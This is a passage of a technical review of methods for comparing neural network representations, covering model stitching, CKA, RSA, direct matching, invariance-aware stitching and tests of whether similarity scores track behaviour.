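In the next test, the researchers replaced the sender with artificial clusters. They picked ten random points in activity space, scattered further points around each, and trained a stitch to pass them to the digit network. These clusters worked as well as a real sender. In a related test at one layer of an MNIST network, widening the clusters lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, while the intact network scored 98 per cent. Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds largely because representations form well-separated clusters, and these results fit that explanation.

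The clearest demonstration used a single network as both sender and receiver. The researchers cut it, rejoined it with a stitch, and trained the stitch on the usual digits with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. When they cut the network at later layers, it did about as well on the shifted labels as it originally had on the correct ones. The network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart, but the stitch could still substitute one for the other. In the same way, two systems could make opposite choices from the same representation.

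Smith and colleagues also counted the directions of activity in the receiver's first layer after the stitch whose variance was at least a thousandth of the largest. When they stitched before the second or third block, the count differed clearly between a sender trained on digits with random colours and one trained on digits with matching colours, though both combinations were accurate. So the receiver reached similar answers from different activity. The count is only supporting evidence, because it doesn't identify the cue, and equal counts would not have shown that the activity was the same.

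### Larger networks and the missing control

The researchers repeated the tests with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the other networks had learned from "stylized" versions of the photographs, in which local texture no longer reveals the category, so the network had to rely on shape. Another recognized ten kinds of bird from recordings of their songs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for stitches at three depths.

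| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

Stitching failed at every depth for the stylized sender, probably because it classified only 56 per cent of its own stylized images correctly, so its clusters were already poor. Stitching also failed for the noise in the first two positions, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have helped.

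The birdsong result sounds the most surprising but is probably the least informative. (The text and the results table in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* differ on which network was the sender, but the table fits the baseline, which is the birdsong network's own accuracy.) The combination beat the baseline only when the stitch came just before the classifier. At that point only one linear layer of the receiver remains, and a linear stitch followed by a linear layer can normally reproduce any linear classifier of the sender's activity. The 88.4 per cent therefore shows that an ImageNet network can separate ten categories of photograph, which is what it was trained to do. It provides almost no information about birdsong, and any successful stitch at that position has the same weakness.

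A defender of stitching could object that most of these tests don't follow the original procedure. Bansal and colleagues trained the stitch on the receiver's own task, whereas Smith and colleagues often trained it on a different one, such as naming colours through a digit network. They did this to exclude leaked information, but as a result the tests with colour patches, noise and birdsong don't show how often ordinary stitching misleads. The first experiment, with coloured digits, is closer to normal practice.

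The defender could also argue that Bansal and colleagues' own check, which uses an untrained sender, would have shown that these tasks were too easy. In the colour-patch test, an untrained sender also reached 100 per cent, since even random filters keep different colours apart. On the coloured digits, an untrained sender did better than the digit network stitched to itself. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues ran the check for only one of their architectures and never made it a condition for using the method. It probably should be a condition, but it can only show that training the sender mattered, so a network trained on the wrong cue could still pass.

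The experiments also cast doubt on using stitching to show that one representation is better than another. On the coloured digits, using the plain-colour network as the sender raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent, and the reverse raised the plain-colour network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent. By the usual reasoning, each representation would be better than the other. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5 per cent, so the stitch itself was improving accuracy.

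### Late layers in place of early ones

A similar problem appears between networks trained on the same images for the same task. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and stitched every ordered pair together at every combination of layers. A sender layer could replace almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitching mostly failed with untrained networks.

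Early layers usually respond to local detail and late layers to categories, so a late layer seems a strange substitute for an early one. Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may keep more detail than people assume, or the stitch may "hack" the receiver by giving it activity that it never normally produces but still leads to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched activity was from the receiver's normal activity. It was usually farther than the output of a stitch trained to imitate that activity, but the gap was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

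In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence of hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activity from its activity in response to unrelated images, then applied it to the stitched activity. The detector usually separated stitched from normal activity completely. Sometimes it did so even when a layer was stitched to itself and the stitch started out copying its input exactly, because training had moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

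### Matching activity instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity blame the way researchers train the stitch. If h is the part of the receiver that the sender replaces, the whole receiver is $g\circ h$. Task-loss matching, the usual method, adjusts the stitch until the final answers fit the labels y. Direct matching adjusts it until the stitched activity resembles the activity that the receiver's own early layers would have produced:

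$$\text{task loss: }\min_s\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\big(g(s(f(x))),\,y\big)\big]\qquad\text{direct: }\min_s\,\mathbb E\,\big\|s(f(x))-h(x)\big\|$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs and $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong an answer is. Direct matching amounts to a linear regression from one network to the other. The researcher can then report the regression error, or run the receiver on the predicted activity and report its accuracy.

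Balogh and Jelasity compared the methods on ten residual networks and ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it matched a layer to the one at the same depth in another copy of the network.

| Method | Itself, residual | Itself, transformer | Same depth, residual | Same depth, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
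| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Failing to match a layer with itself is a serious flaw in a similarity measure. Ties may explain part of the failure, since task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy for many pairs of layers and small fluctuations could decide which pair scored highest. But a measure that rates most layers as nearly identical isn't much use for comparing them. In the transformers, none of the methods often found the layer at the same depth, so layers at equal depth may not correspond there.

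Direct matching has the opposite fault, because regression can miss low-variance directions that the receiver relies on. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching performed clearly worse than task-loss matching and ruined the combined network's accuracy at several layers. When they started from the regression solution and trained the stitch on the task, performance improved while the match in activity got worse. They also stitched a network to itself and lowered the CKA between the original and stitched activity to below 0.7, with almost no loss of accuracy. A poor direct match can therefore reflect differences that have little effect on the receiver's later layers.

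Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of different cues either. Suppose every 7 in a set of images is on a red background. A colour network can't tell one 7 from another, but regression can map everything red to the digit network's average activity for 7s. In a late layer, all the 7s produce similar activity, so that average is a good match for each of them.

### Forward and backward compatibility

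Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that ordinary stitching tests only half of what matters. It tests forward compatibility, which means that the receiver's late layers can work with the sender's activity. They add backward compatibility, which concerns the differences between inputs that the sender ignores. If the sender responds identically to two images x and x′, then f(x) = f(x′), and the combined network must give both the same output, whatever the stitch does. It can imitate the receiver on both images only if the receiver also treats them alike:

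$$f(x)=f(x')\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; g(h(x))\approx g(h(x'))$$

A colour network might respond identically to a plain red image and a red image with a 7 on it, but a digit network wouldn't, so the pair fails the requirement.

The test, which they call invariance-aware stitching, looks for such pairs automatically:

1. Take a training image and record the sender's activity at the layer to be stitched.
2. Start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activity is almost the same as for the original.
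3. Do this for the whole training set, and train the stitch on the artificial images to reproduce the intact receiver's response to them.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its output probabilities agree with the receiver's.

If the receiver, like the sender, responds to the artificial images as it does to the originals, the stitch learns the same map as it would from ordinary photographs. Otherwise, it learns to reproduce responses that have little to do with the originals, and agreement drops on ordinary images. The third step must use the receiver's own responses as the target. If the stitch trained on the original labels instead, the test would detect nothing, because the sender responds to the artificial images as it does to the real ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues used training on labels as a control. The scores stayed about as high as in ordinary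 stitching, which suggests that the artificial images matched the originals closely enough in the sender.

The main experiment stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy with a different random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour revealed the category. The last network did little better than chance on photographs without the pattern, but ordinary stitching scored it as highly similar to the classifier at late layers, whether the stitch was trained on labels, on the receiver's outputs or by direct matching. With invariance-aware stitching, its similarity quickly fell to chance. The other three senders scored in the expected order, with the classifier itself highest.

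The method also removed most of a second kind of false match, in which the stitch uses a cue that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a sender trained on ten ImageNet categories into the CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with the telltale pixels, which neither network had seen before. They measured how much agreement fell when they swapped the pixel patterns between categories, so that the pixels no longer matched the category. Agreement fell substantially for every form of ordinary stitching but often barely changed for the invariance-aware versions.

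Some networks are trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that these robust networks are functionally similar to ordinary ones. A third comparison, using invariance-aware stitching, showed differences between the two kinds that ordinary stitching had missed. Pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

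The method may be too demanding for some purposes. The artificial images start as noise and may not resemble real photographs, so two networks could use the same features on every real photograph and still fail because they respond differently to these images. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true similarity to check the scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. Their judgement that the new scores are better rests mainly on cases like the pixel network, where the right answer is fairly obvious. These cases are good evidence that the method detects large differences in cues, but weaker evidence about how to interpret intermediate scores.

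### What to infer from success and failure

When a stitch trained on the task succeeds, the sender's layer must separate the classes well enough for the stitch and the receiver's late layers to tell them apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses information theory to describe what such a limited reader can extract. If an untrained sender fails at the same layer, the sender's training probably contributed to the separation. These results don't show that the two networks rely on the same features, so they aren't enough to establish a shared concept.

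If direct matching succeeds, the sender's activity also predicts the receiver's activity on the tested images, in the respects that affect the receiver's later layers. This is more informative at early layers, before the receiver has reduced its inputs to a few tight clusters. Success on the invariance-aware test is better evidence of shared concepts, because it requires that input changes that barely affect the sender also have little effect on the receiver.

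Because task-loss matching succeeds so easily, its failures can be more informative than its successes, and Balogh and Jelasity still recommend it for showing that two representations are not functionally similar. But a stitch can also fail because training didn't find a good solution. As Csiszárik and colleagues point out, the measured performance is a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve. When they trained stitches between the same two networks, some of the 50 random starts ended in poor solutions, while the 50 starts from regression solutions did consistently well. In one of Smith and colleagues' tests with noise clusters, accuracy ranged from about 40 to 80 per cent depending on where the stitch's training started. A failure is therefore convincing only if the stitch was trained from several starting points, including the regression solution, and the sender performs the task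 well on its own.

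## Can two systems represent inputs alike and still compute different things?

Two systems can compute different things from identical representations, or the same thing from representations that hardly match. Stitching experiments suggested this, but a stitch is an extra trained layer that may perform part of the computation itself. In the simplest kind of network, one line of algebra is enough to show that neither the representation nor the output determines the other.

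### One output, many representations

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, $W_1$, to produce the hidden layer's activity. It then multiplies that activity by a second matrix, $W_2$, to produce the output. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first layer, and its inverse before the second, leaves the output unchanged:

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

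But the hidden activity is now $QW_1x$ instead of $W_1x$, and its CKA with the original can fall if $Q$ stretches some directions more than others.

Suppose three networks, each with two hidden units and one output, take as input the same four objects, each large or small and red or blue. The variable s is 1 for large objects and −1 for small ones, and c is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones.

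| Network | Hidden activity | Readout weights | Output | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10s, c | 0.1, 1 | s + c | 1 |
| B | s, 10c | 1, 0.1 | s + c | 0.02 |
| C | 10s, c | 0.1, −1 | s − c | 1 |

Systems A and B give the same output for every object, but size dominates A's hidden layer and colour dominates B's, so their CKA is close to zero. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives 0.5. They are equivalent only under linear regression, which gives an R² of 1 in both directions.

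Networks A and C have exactly the same hidden activity, so any measure that compares hidden layers gives them a perfect score. Yet their outputs are uncorrelated. For large red, large blue, small red and small blue objects, A outputs 2, 0, 0 and −2, while C outputs 0, 2, −2 and 0. The networks differ only in the sign of one readout weight, and RSA, CKA, regression and Procrustes don't take readout weights into account.

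Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task with the smallest possible error. The hidden layer has even more freedom than Q allows. It must keep the information the task needs, but it can also carry other information, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out.

They call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine its table of inner products between inputs, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on which of the many solutions the network has. A and B have task-agnostic representations because they solve the same task but have different tables. Task-specific representations occur in economical solutions, such as those with the smallest sum of squared hidden activity and squared readout weights. The hidden activity in these solutions can still rotate, but its geometry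 is fixed.

In one of their tasks, a network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories that included living things, plants and vegetables. In the solution with the least activity and the smallest readout weights, items close in the hierarchy had similar hidden activity. In another solution, the hidden activity formed the shape of an elephant, and the network answered just as well.

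The researchers did something similar with a network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative input and pass on positive input unchanged. They altered the network until a picture of its hidden activity in response to 1,024 training images resembled two elephants, while requiring it to give every training image the same label as before.

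A network can assign the same labels with different confidence, so they also tried changes that preserve its outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, or duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes were enough to make the geometry task-agnostic.

### Similarity scores on a random walk

Braun and colleagues also tested what happens to similarity scores when networks move among solutions. They changed the weights in small random steps, making sure each network still solved its task, and compared pairs of networks along the way, including pairs that computed the same function and pairs that computed different ones.

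Braun and colleagues found that linear regression scores were slightly higher on average when the networks computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks' activity well even when the functions differed, and scores were lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one. Task-agnostic networks encode more directions of the input, including irrelevant ones, so the regression has more information to use. Task-specific networks lack some of that information, so they can't fully predict task-agnostic activity. A network that encodes more about its input can have the same advantage in predicting brain activity.

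RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but some pairs with the same function still scored below perfect, because keeping hidden activity small and keeping all the weights small lead to different geometries. RSA therefore reliably indicated whether functions matched only between task-specific networks that kept the same quantity small.

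Neuroscientists have found that the brain's responses to a stimulus can drift over time, in several species and brain regions. Braun and colleagues suggest that such drift need not mean the brain's function has changed. In their simulations, a linear decoder trained on a network's initial activity soon failed, although the network's output had not changed. However, a rotation alone would make the old decoder fail while leaving CKA at 1, so the decoder's failure doesn't imply that the geometry changed.

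### Why noisy weights restrict the geometry

If many different hidden representations can support the same computation, it is puzzling that trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect the structure of their tasks. Braun and colleagues considered whether useful properties of a network could explain this. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, because in their linear networks the solutions that generalize best include some with task-agnostic representations.

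Robustness to noise in the input doesn't explain it either. If each input contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}$$

A network's robustness to input noise depends only on the product of its two weight matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix Q and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged, so a network can be as robust as possible to input noise and still have almost any hidden geometry.

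Noise in the weights has a different effect. Noise in the readout weights multiplies the hidden activity, so it does more damage when the activity is large. Noise in the first layer passes through the readout, so it does more damage when the readout weights are large. If H holds the hidden activity for all n inputs, and the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

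Minimizing the sum in brackets gives a task-specific geometry. The sum is about 405 for networks A and B, but it can be as low as about 5.7 for a network that outputs s + c. That minimizing network represents only s + c, along a single direction. The minimizing network for s − c represents only s − c, and CKA between the two is 0. Noise in the weights therefore penalizes the kind of shared representation that lets A and C compute different outputs. Networks with the same geometry can still compute different outputs, though, since the minimizing network for −(s + c) has the same geometry as the one for s + c.

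The researchers checked the noise results on ReLU networks that classify digits, starting from eight random initializations. They made altered versions of each network that preserved its function by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Input noise hurt only the networks whose weights they had altered in directions absent from the training images.

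These results suggest why representations might match across systems. Connections between neurons are unreliable, and gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, so both brains and trained networks may tend towards economical, task-specific geometry. If they do, the elephant examples are a poor guide to what ordinary training produces. But Braun and colleagues proved their results without assuming any learning method, and caution that a preference for economical solutions needs evidence in each case.

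### Same score, different organization

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example than the elephants, because the researchers changed how the units were organized during training. Some networks learned to classify digits in the usual way. Others were trained with an added penalty that pulled together the responses of units with the same preferred digit, so that the units formed groups of specialists. Both kinds were about 98.5 per cent accurate.

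RSA and CKA treat each input as a point whose position depends on the activity of all the units. The researchers instead treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the inputs. In an ordinary network, these points formed a continuous cloud, while in a network trained with the penalty they formed clusters. To compare clouds, the researchers used Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching of points that best preserves the distances within each cloud. They converted this distance into a similarity score on which 1 means the shapes are the same.

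The table gives averages over 20 networks of each kind. The first three rows measure similarity to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap of units credited for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of units with the same preferred digit to connect | 0.277 | 0.501 |
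| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The credit in the fourth row comes from an attribution method that combines each unit's activity with how much a small change in that activity would affect the output. The fourth row describes the fully connected layer, and the fifth describes the second convolutional layer.

The penalty directly changed what Gromov–Wasserstein similarity measures, so the drop in that similarity is not surprising. The other differences are better evidence that the networks work differently, but they vary in size. The connections changed a lot, the overlap between digits changed modestly, and accuracy on blurred images fell by less than four percentage points. Bertram and colleagues describe the internal architectures as "fundamentally different", which seems too strong for the results as a whole. It is also unclear whether the networks have different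 concepts, since both distinguish the same ten digits and one may just use specialized units where the other spreads the work over many.

The same paper shows that a high score may reflect only a small part of a system. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, as few as 5 per cent of the neurons, if chosen for being informative, could almost perfectly reproduce the full population's scores. A random selection also gave scores near the maximum for RSA and CKA.

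Bertram and colleagues still consider these metrics informative about how well a population's activity can support decoding for a given set of stimuli, but they recommend reporting a measure of internal organization alongside them.

### What activity alone cannot determine

A better formula for comparing activity would not distinguish networks A and C, because their activity is the same. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result about how training on different tasks would change the weights of a network's last layer, called the head.

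For one example, the change that training makes to the head depends on the activity a that enters it and the error e in its output. The gradient is the product of the two. If a second task has activity a′ and error e′, the inner product of the gradients is

$$(a\cdot a')\,(e\cdot e')$$

The activity can therefore be identical while the gradients are orthogonal. For example, two tasks might share a frozen network and the same list of possible outputs, but one uses only the animal labels and the other only the vehicle labels. If each task ignores the other's labels, its errors on those labels are zero, so e · e′ is always zero.

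Sweeney measures how similar the changes are with Fisher alignment, $A_F$. This is a cosine between two matrices, each of which averages the products of a task's gradients with themselves. Let $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ be the activity for two tasks on the same test inputs. The theorem states that for any metric M that uses only activity, there are tasks with $Z_i=Z_j$ for which

$$M(Z_i,Z_j)=M(Z_i,Z_i),\qquad A_F(i,j)=0,\qquad A_F(i,i)=1$$

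The two tasks get the same CKA score as a task compared with itself, although training on them would push the head in unrelated directions. So no formula can convert a CKA score into Fisher alignment. The theorem applies to every metric computed only from activity, because activity contains no information about which labels a task uses.

An experiment by Sweeney shows that the problem in the proof can also arise in language models. Sweeney kept the beginning of a prompt fixed and changed only the word the model had to give as the label, so the activity was identical across tasks. A method that used only activity to choose the best task to train on first was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors was right 66.7 per cent of the time. In a comparison of 100 text domains, which differ in more natural ways, activity-only methods were competitive.

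Sweeney limits the theorem to the head and to tasks with a shared set of outputs, and doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative. The result is about how networks would change with further training, not what they compute now. But both depend on something outside the hidden activity, which is the error in Sweeney's case and the readout in the case of A and C.

### CKA as agreement between decoders

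There is a good argument that representational geometry must have some connection to function. Later layers often begin by taking weighted sums of the activity they receive, so they can use information that a linear decoder can extract. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures the average agreement between such decoders across many possible tasks.

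Let X be one system's centred activity for n inputs, and let z be a target that assigns a number to each input. The decoder is a set of weights w that makes the decoded values Xw match the target as strongly as possible, with a penalty b on large weights:

$$\max_w\;\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2$$

The best weights are $w^*=X^\top z/(nb)$, so the decoded values are $XX^\top z/(nb)$. Up to a constant, this is the target $z$ multiplied by $K=XX^\top$, the table of inner products that CKA uses. The second system's decoded values are likewise proportional to $Lz$, where $L$ is its own table of inner products. The inner product of the two sets of decoded values is therefore proportional to $z^\top KLz$.

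If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the average of $z^\top KLz$ over these targets is proportional to tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Dividing this average by the geometric mean of the averages for each system paired with itself gives CKA. A score of 0.9 is therefore a normalized average of how well the decoders' outputs agree.

This gives CKA a clearer meaning, but "agree" includes the strength of the decoded signal. A decoder can recover size and colour without error from either network A or network B. But because of the penalty on weights, A's decoded signal for size is 100 times as strong as B's, and its signal for colour is one hundredth as strong. Their CKA of 0.02 reflects this difference in strength. Penalizing the strength of the decoded signal instead of the weights turns the average into a form of canonical correlation analysis,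 which gives A and B a perfect score.

An average over targets can also hide a failure on the one that matters. When noise replaced one small component of a four-component layer, CKA stayed at 0.99 because most targets also depend on the large component. The average also includes many targets no real system would need to decode, since it assumes similar inputs are no more likely than dissimilar ones to have similar labels.

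Harvey and colleagues derive the best-case, worst-case and average agreement between decoders, and suggest using a fixed target when researchers have a specific hypothesis. A fixed target is therefore better for claims about a particular concept. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the decoders, but the reverse holds only when the activity has few effective dimensions.

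All of this assumes, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge, that what a decoder can extract from a system is at least an imperfect proxy for what the system does. Their answer to how much geometry implies about function begins with "Potentially, not very much".

### Sufficient for a new readout

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* concludes that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. This seems to contradict the example of A and C, but the conclusion is correct under the paper's definitions, which do not refer to what the systems' own readouts do.

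Usable information is the amount by which a representation Z reduces uncertainty about a target Y for a limited set of predictors, $\mathcal V$, such as all linear ones:

$$\text{usable information}=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\text{loss}(f\text{ without }Z)\;-\;\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\text{loss}(f\text{ with }Z)$$

Each minimum is the lowest loss that any predictor f in the set achieves when predicting Y. A layer may contain a fact about its input but encode it in a way that no linear predictor can extract.

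The paper calls two representations functionally similar for a target Y if, once either is known, the other adds no information about Y. It calls them representationally similar if the same is true for the input itself. Because Y is computed from the input, representational similarity implies functional similarity. The converse is false because two representations can contain the same information about Y but different information about other aspects of the input.

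A and C meet the definition of functional similarity for both s + c and s − c. A new readout on A's hidden layer could output s − c, and one on C's could output s + c. But A's and C's existing readouts compute different things. The paper acknowledges that equal information guarantees identical outputs only for perfect readouts trained for the same target, not for arbitrary ones. Sufficiency therefore concerns what a newly trained readout could extract, while Braun and colleagues' result concerns what a system's existing readout does with the same activity.

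The experiments in the paper don't test cases like A and C. They cover 58 vision networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, and measure functional similarity by stitching. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. But the researchers compared only networks trained on the same dataset and scored them on the same kind of classification, so the readouts already served the same purpose. High functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low, as it is for A and B under CKA.

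The sufficiency result also requires a demanding kind of similarity. The experiments measured how well each layer could reconstruct the other and took the lower of the two scores. In simple fully connected networks, CKA and RSA tracked this measure closely, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91, but the paper treats them only as empirical proxies. A CKA of 0.9 therefore doesn't provide the guarantee, even for a new readout. The guarantee also depends on which maps are permitted. For A and B, reconstruction is perfect if any linear map is allowed, but it explains only about 4 per cent of the variance if the map can only rotate the activity and rescale it uniformly.

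The philosopher Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, makes the same distinction for brain recordings. Machine-learning methods can extract correlations from neural activity even if later processes in the brain never use them. Researchers can also reduce a recording to a few dimensions, but those may not be the ones that affect behaviour.

Kieval nevertheless defends RSA as a sometimes useful simplification. A computer chess game is a changing array of pixels, but it is far easier to predict when described in terms of knights and pawns. Similarly, the geometry of a representation may capture a causal pattern that a network and a brain share, even though their parts differ. Kieval requires such patterns to be useful for prediction and to survive small changes in the underlying details. This defence is reasonable, but it requires researchers to show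 that the geometry predicts what the system does next, which a match between two geometries can't establish by itself.

### Do hard tasks force networks to align?

Another reply is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so unusual solutions disappear when a task is hard enough. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who argue that some networks explain object recognition, call this the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into a set of theorems.

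They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map with a constant term turns one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match apart from their scale. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment of the units the task uses. A ReLU counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and the next layer receives its output.

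The proof relies on the kink in a ReLU's response, where the output changes from flat to rising. A linear map cannot remove a kink or move it to a different set of inputs. So if linear maps connect two networks both before and after the ReLUs, every used kink in one network must have a counterpart in the other, and the units behind them must match. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task, and d the number of units in the layer. Then

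$$\text{share of units that match}\;\ge\;\frac md$$

If a task requires 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78 per cent of the layer's units must match. This weakens the argument from the two-layer linear network, which allows any invertible Q because it has no nonlinearity between its layers. With ReLUs between the layers, most choices of Q would change the output.

A second theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They conclude that, for economical solutions to hard tasks, the choice of similarity metric matters little and convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable.

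But the theory makes an exception for the two most popular metrics, RSA and CKA. Duplicating a unit or changing its scale can change their raw scores a great deal, even though the set of matching units stays the same. Networks A and B differ only in the scale of their units, so they are strongly aligned despite a CKA of 0.02. Yamins and Nayebi show that the RSA table can be split into a core that the task requires and a remainder that it doesn't, and that the remainder can dominate the comparison. They propose removing the remainder before computing the score. On this account, a low raw score is weak evidence that two networks solve a hard task differently.

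The theorems are less helpful for interpreting high scores. Zippering shows that if two networks match at the last layer compared, their earlier layers match too. Someone with a high score between hidden layers wants to infer in the opposite direction, from the representation to what the system computes. If the later readouts differ, as they do in A and C, the condition that the networks match doesn't hold at the output.

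Real networks also match only approximately, and the version of zippering for approximate matches multiplies the allowed error by a constant at each layer. If that constant were 2, the allowed squared error would grow about a million times over ten layers, and the guarantee would be useless unless the match at the end were extremely close. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for real architectures.

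It is also unknown how much spare capacity real networks and brains have. The digit network that could hide two elephants evidently had some. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their width, because performance keeps improving as they get larger, and speculate that brains evolved to avoid redundancy because doing so saves energy. They propose testing the claim about models by pruning units or narrowing layers and measuring how quickly performance falls.

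## How well do the scores track behaviour when this is tested?

Networks can give the same answers from very different hidden activity, but researchers engineered the most striking examples. Those examples don't show how often similarity in hidden activity fails to match similarity in behaviour among networks trained for ordinary purposes. To find out, researchers collect many networks, measure how differently they behave, and check whether a similarity metric gives its lowest scores to the pairs whose behaviour differs most.

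Klabunde and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference arises in the final layer. A good metric should detect this difference in representations. If two networks give the same outputs, their representations may still differ, so a low similarity score isn't necessarily a mistake.

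### Deleted components and random starts

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran the first systematic test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted a metric to be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour, and specific, meaning unaffected by changes that don't. They compared CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

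The specificity test used copies of the language model BERT trained from different random initial weights. Projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, placing a seventh layer closer to its counterpart than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

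To check sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the layer's activity, to label film reviews as positive or negative. A metric counted as detecting the deletion once the distance it measured between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance between two copies with different random starts. Before any deletion, the probe was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

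| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the damage only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This fits with how heavily CKA weights high-variance components.

Both checks rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure:

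1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as layer depth or random start.
2. Measure a behaviour f for each, such as probe accuracy, and take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, A. (A weak model makes a poor reference, because other weak models may make different mistakes.)
3. For every other representation B, compute the difference in behaviour, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the metric's distance, d(A, B).
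4. Report the rank correlation between the two lists.

The table shows some of the results, all for BERT models except the last row. The researchers could not compute projection-weighted CCA for the image classifiers, which had more units than inputs.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
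| Random start and deleted components | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
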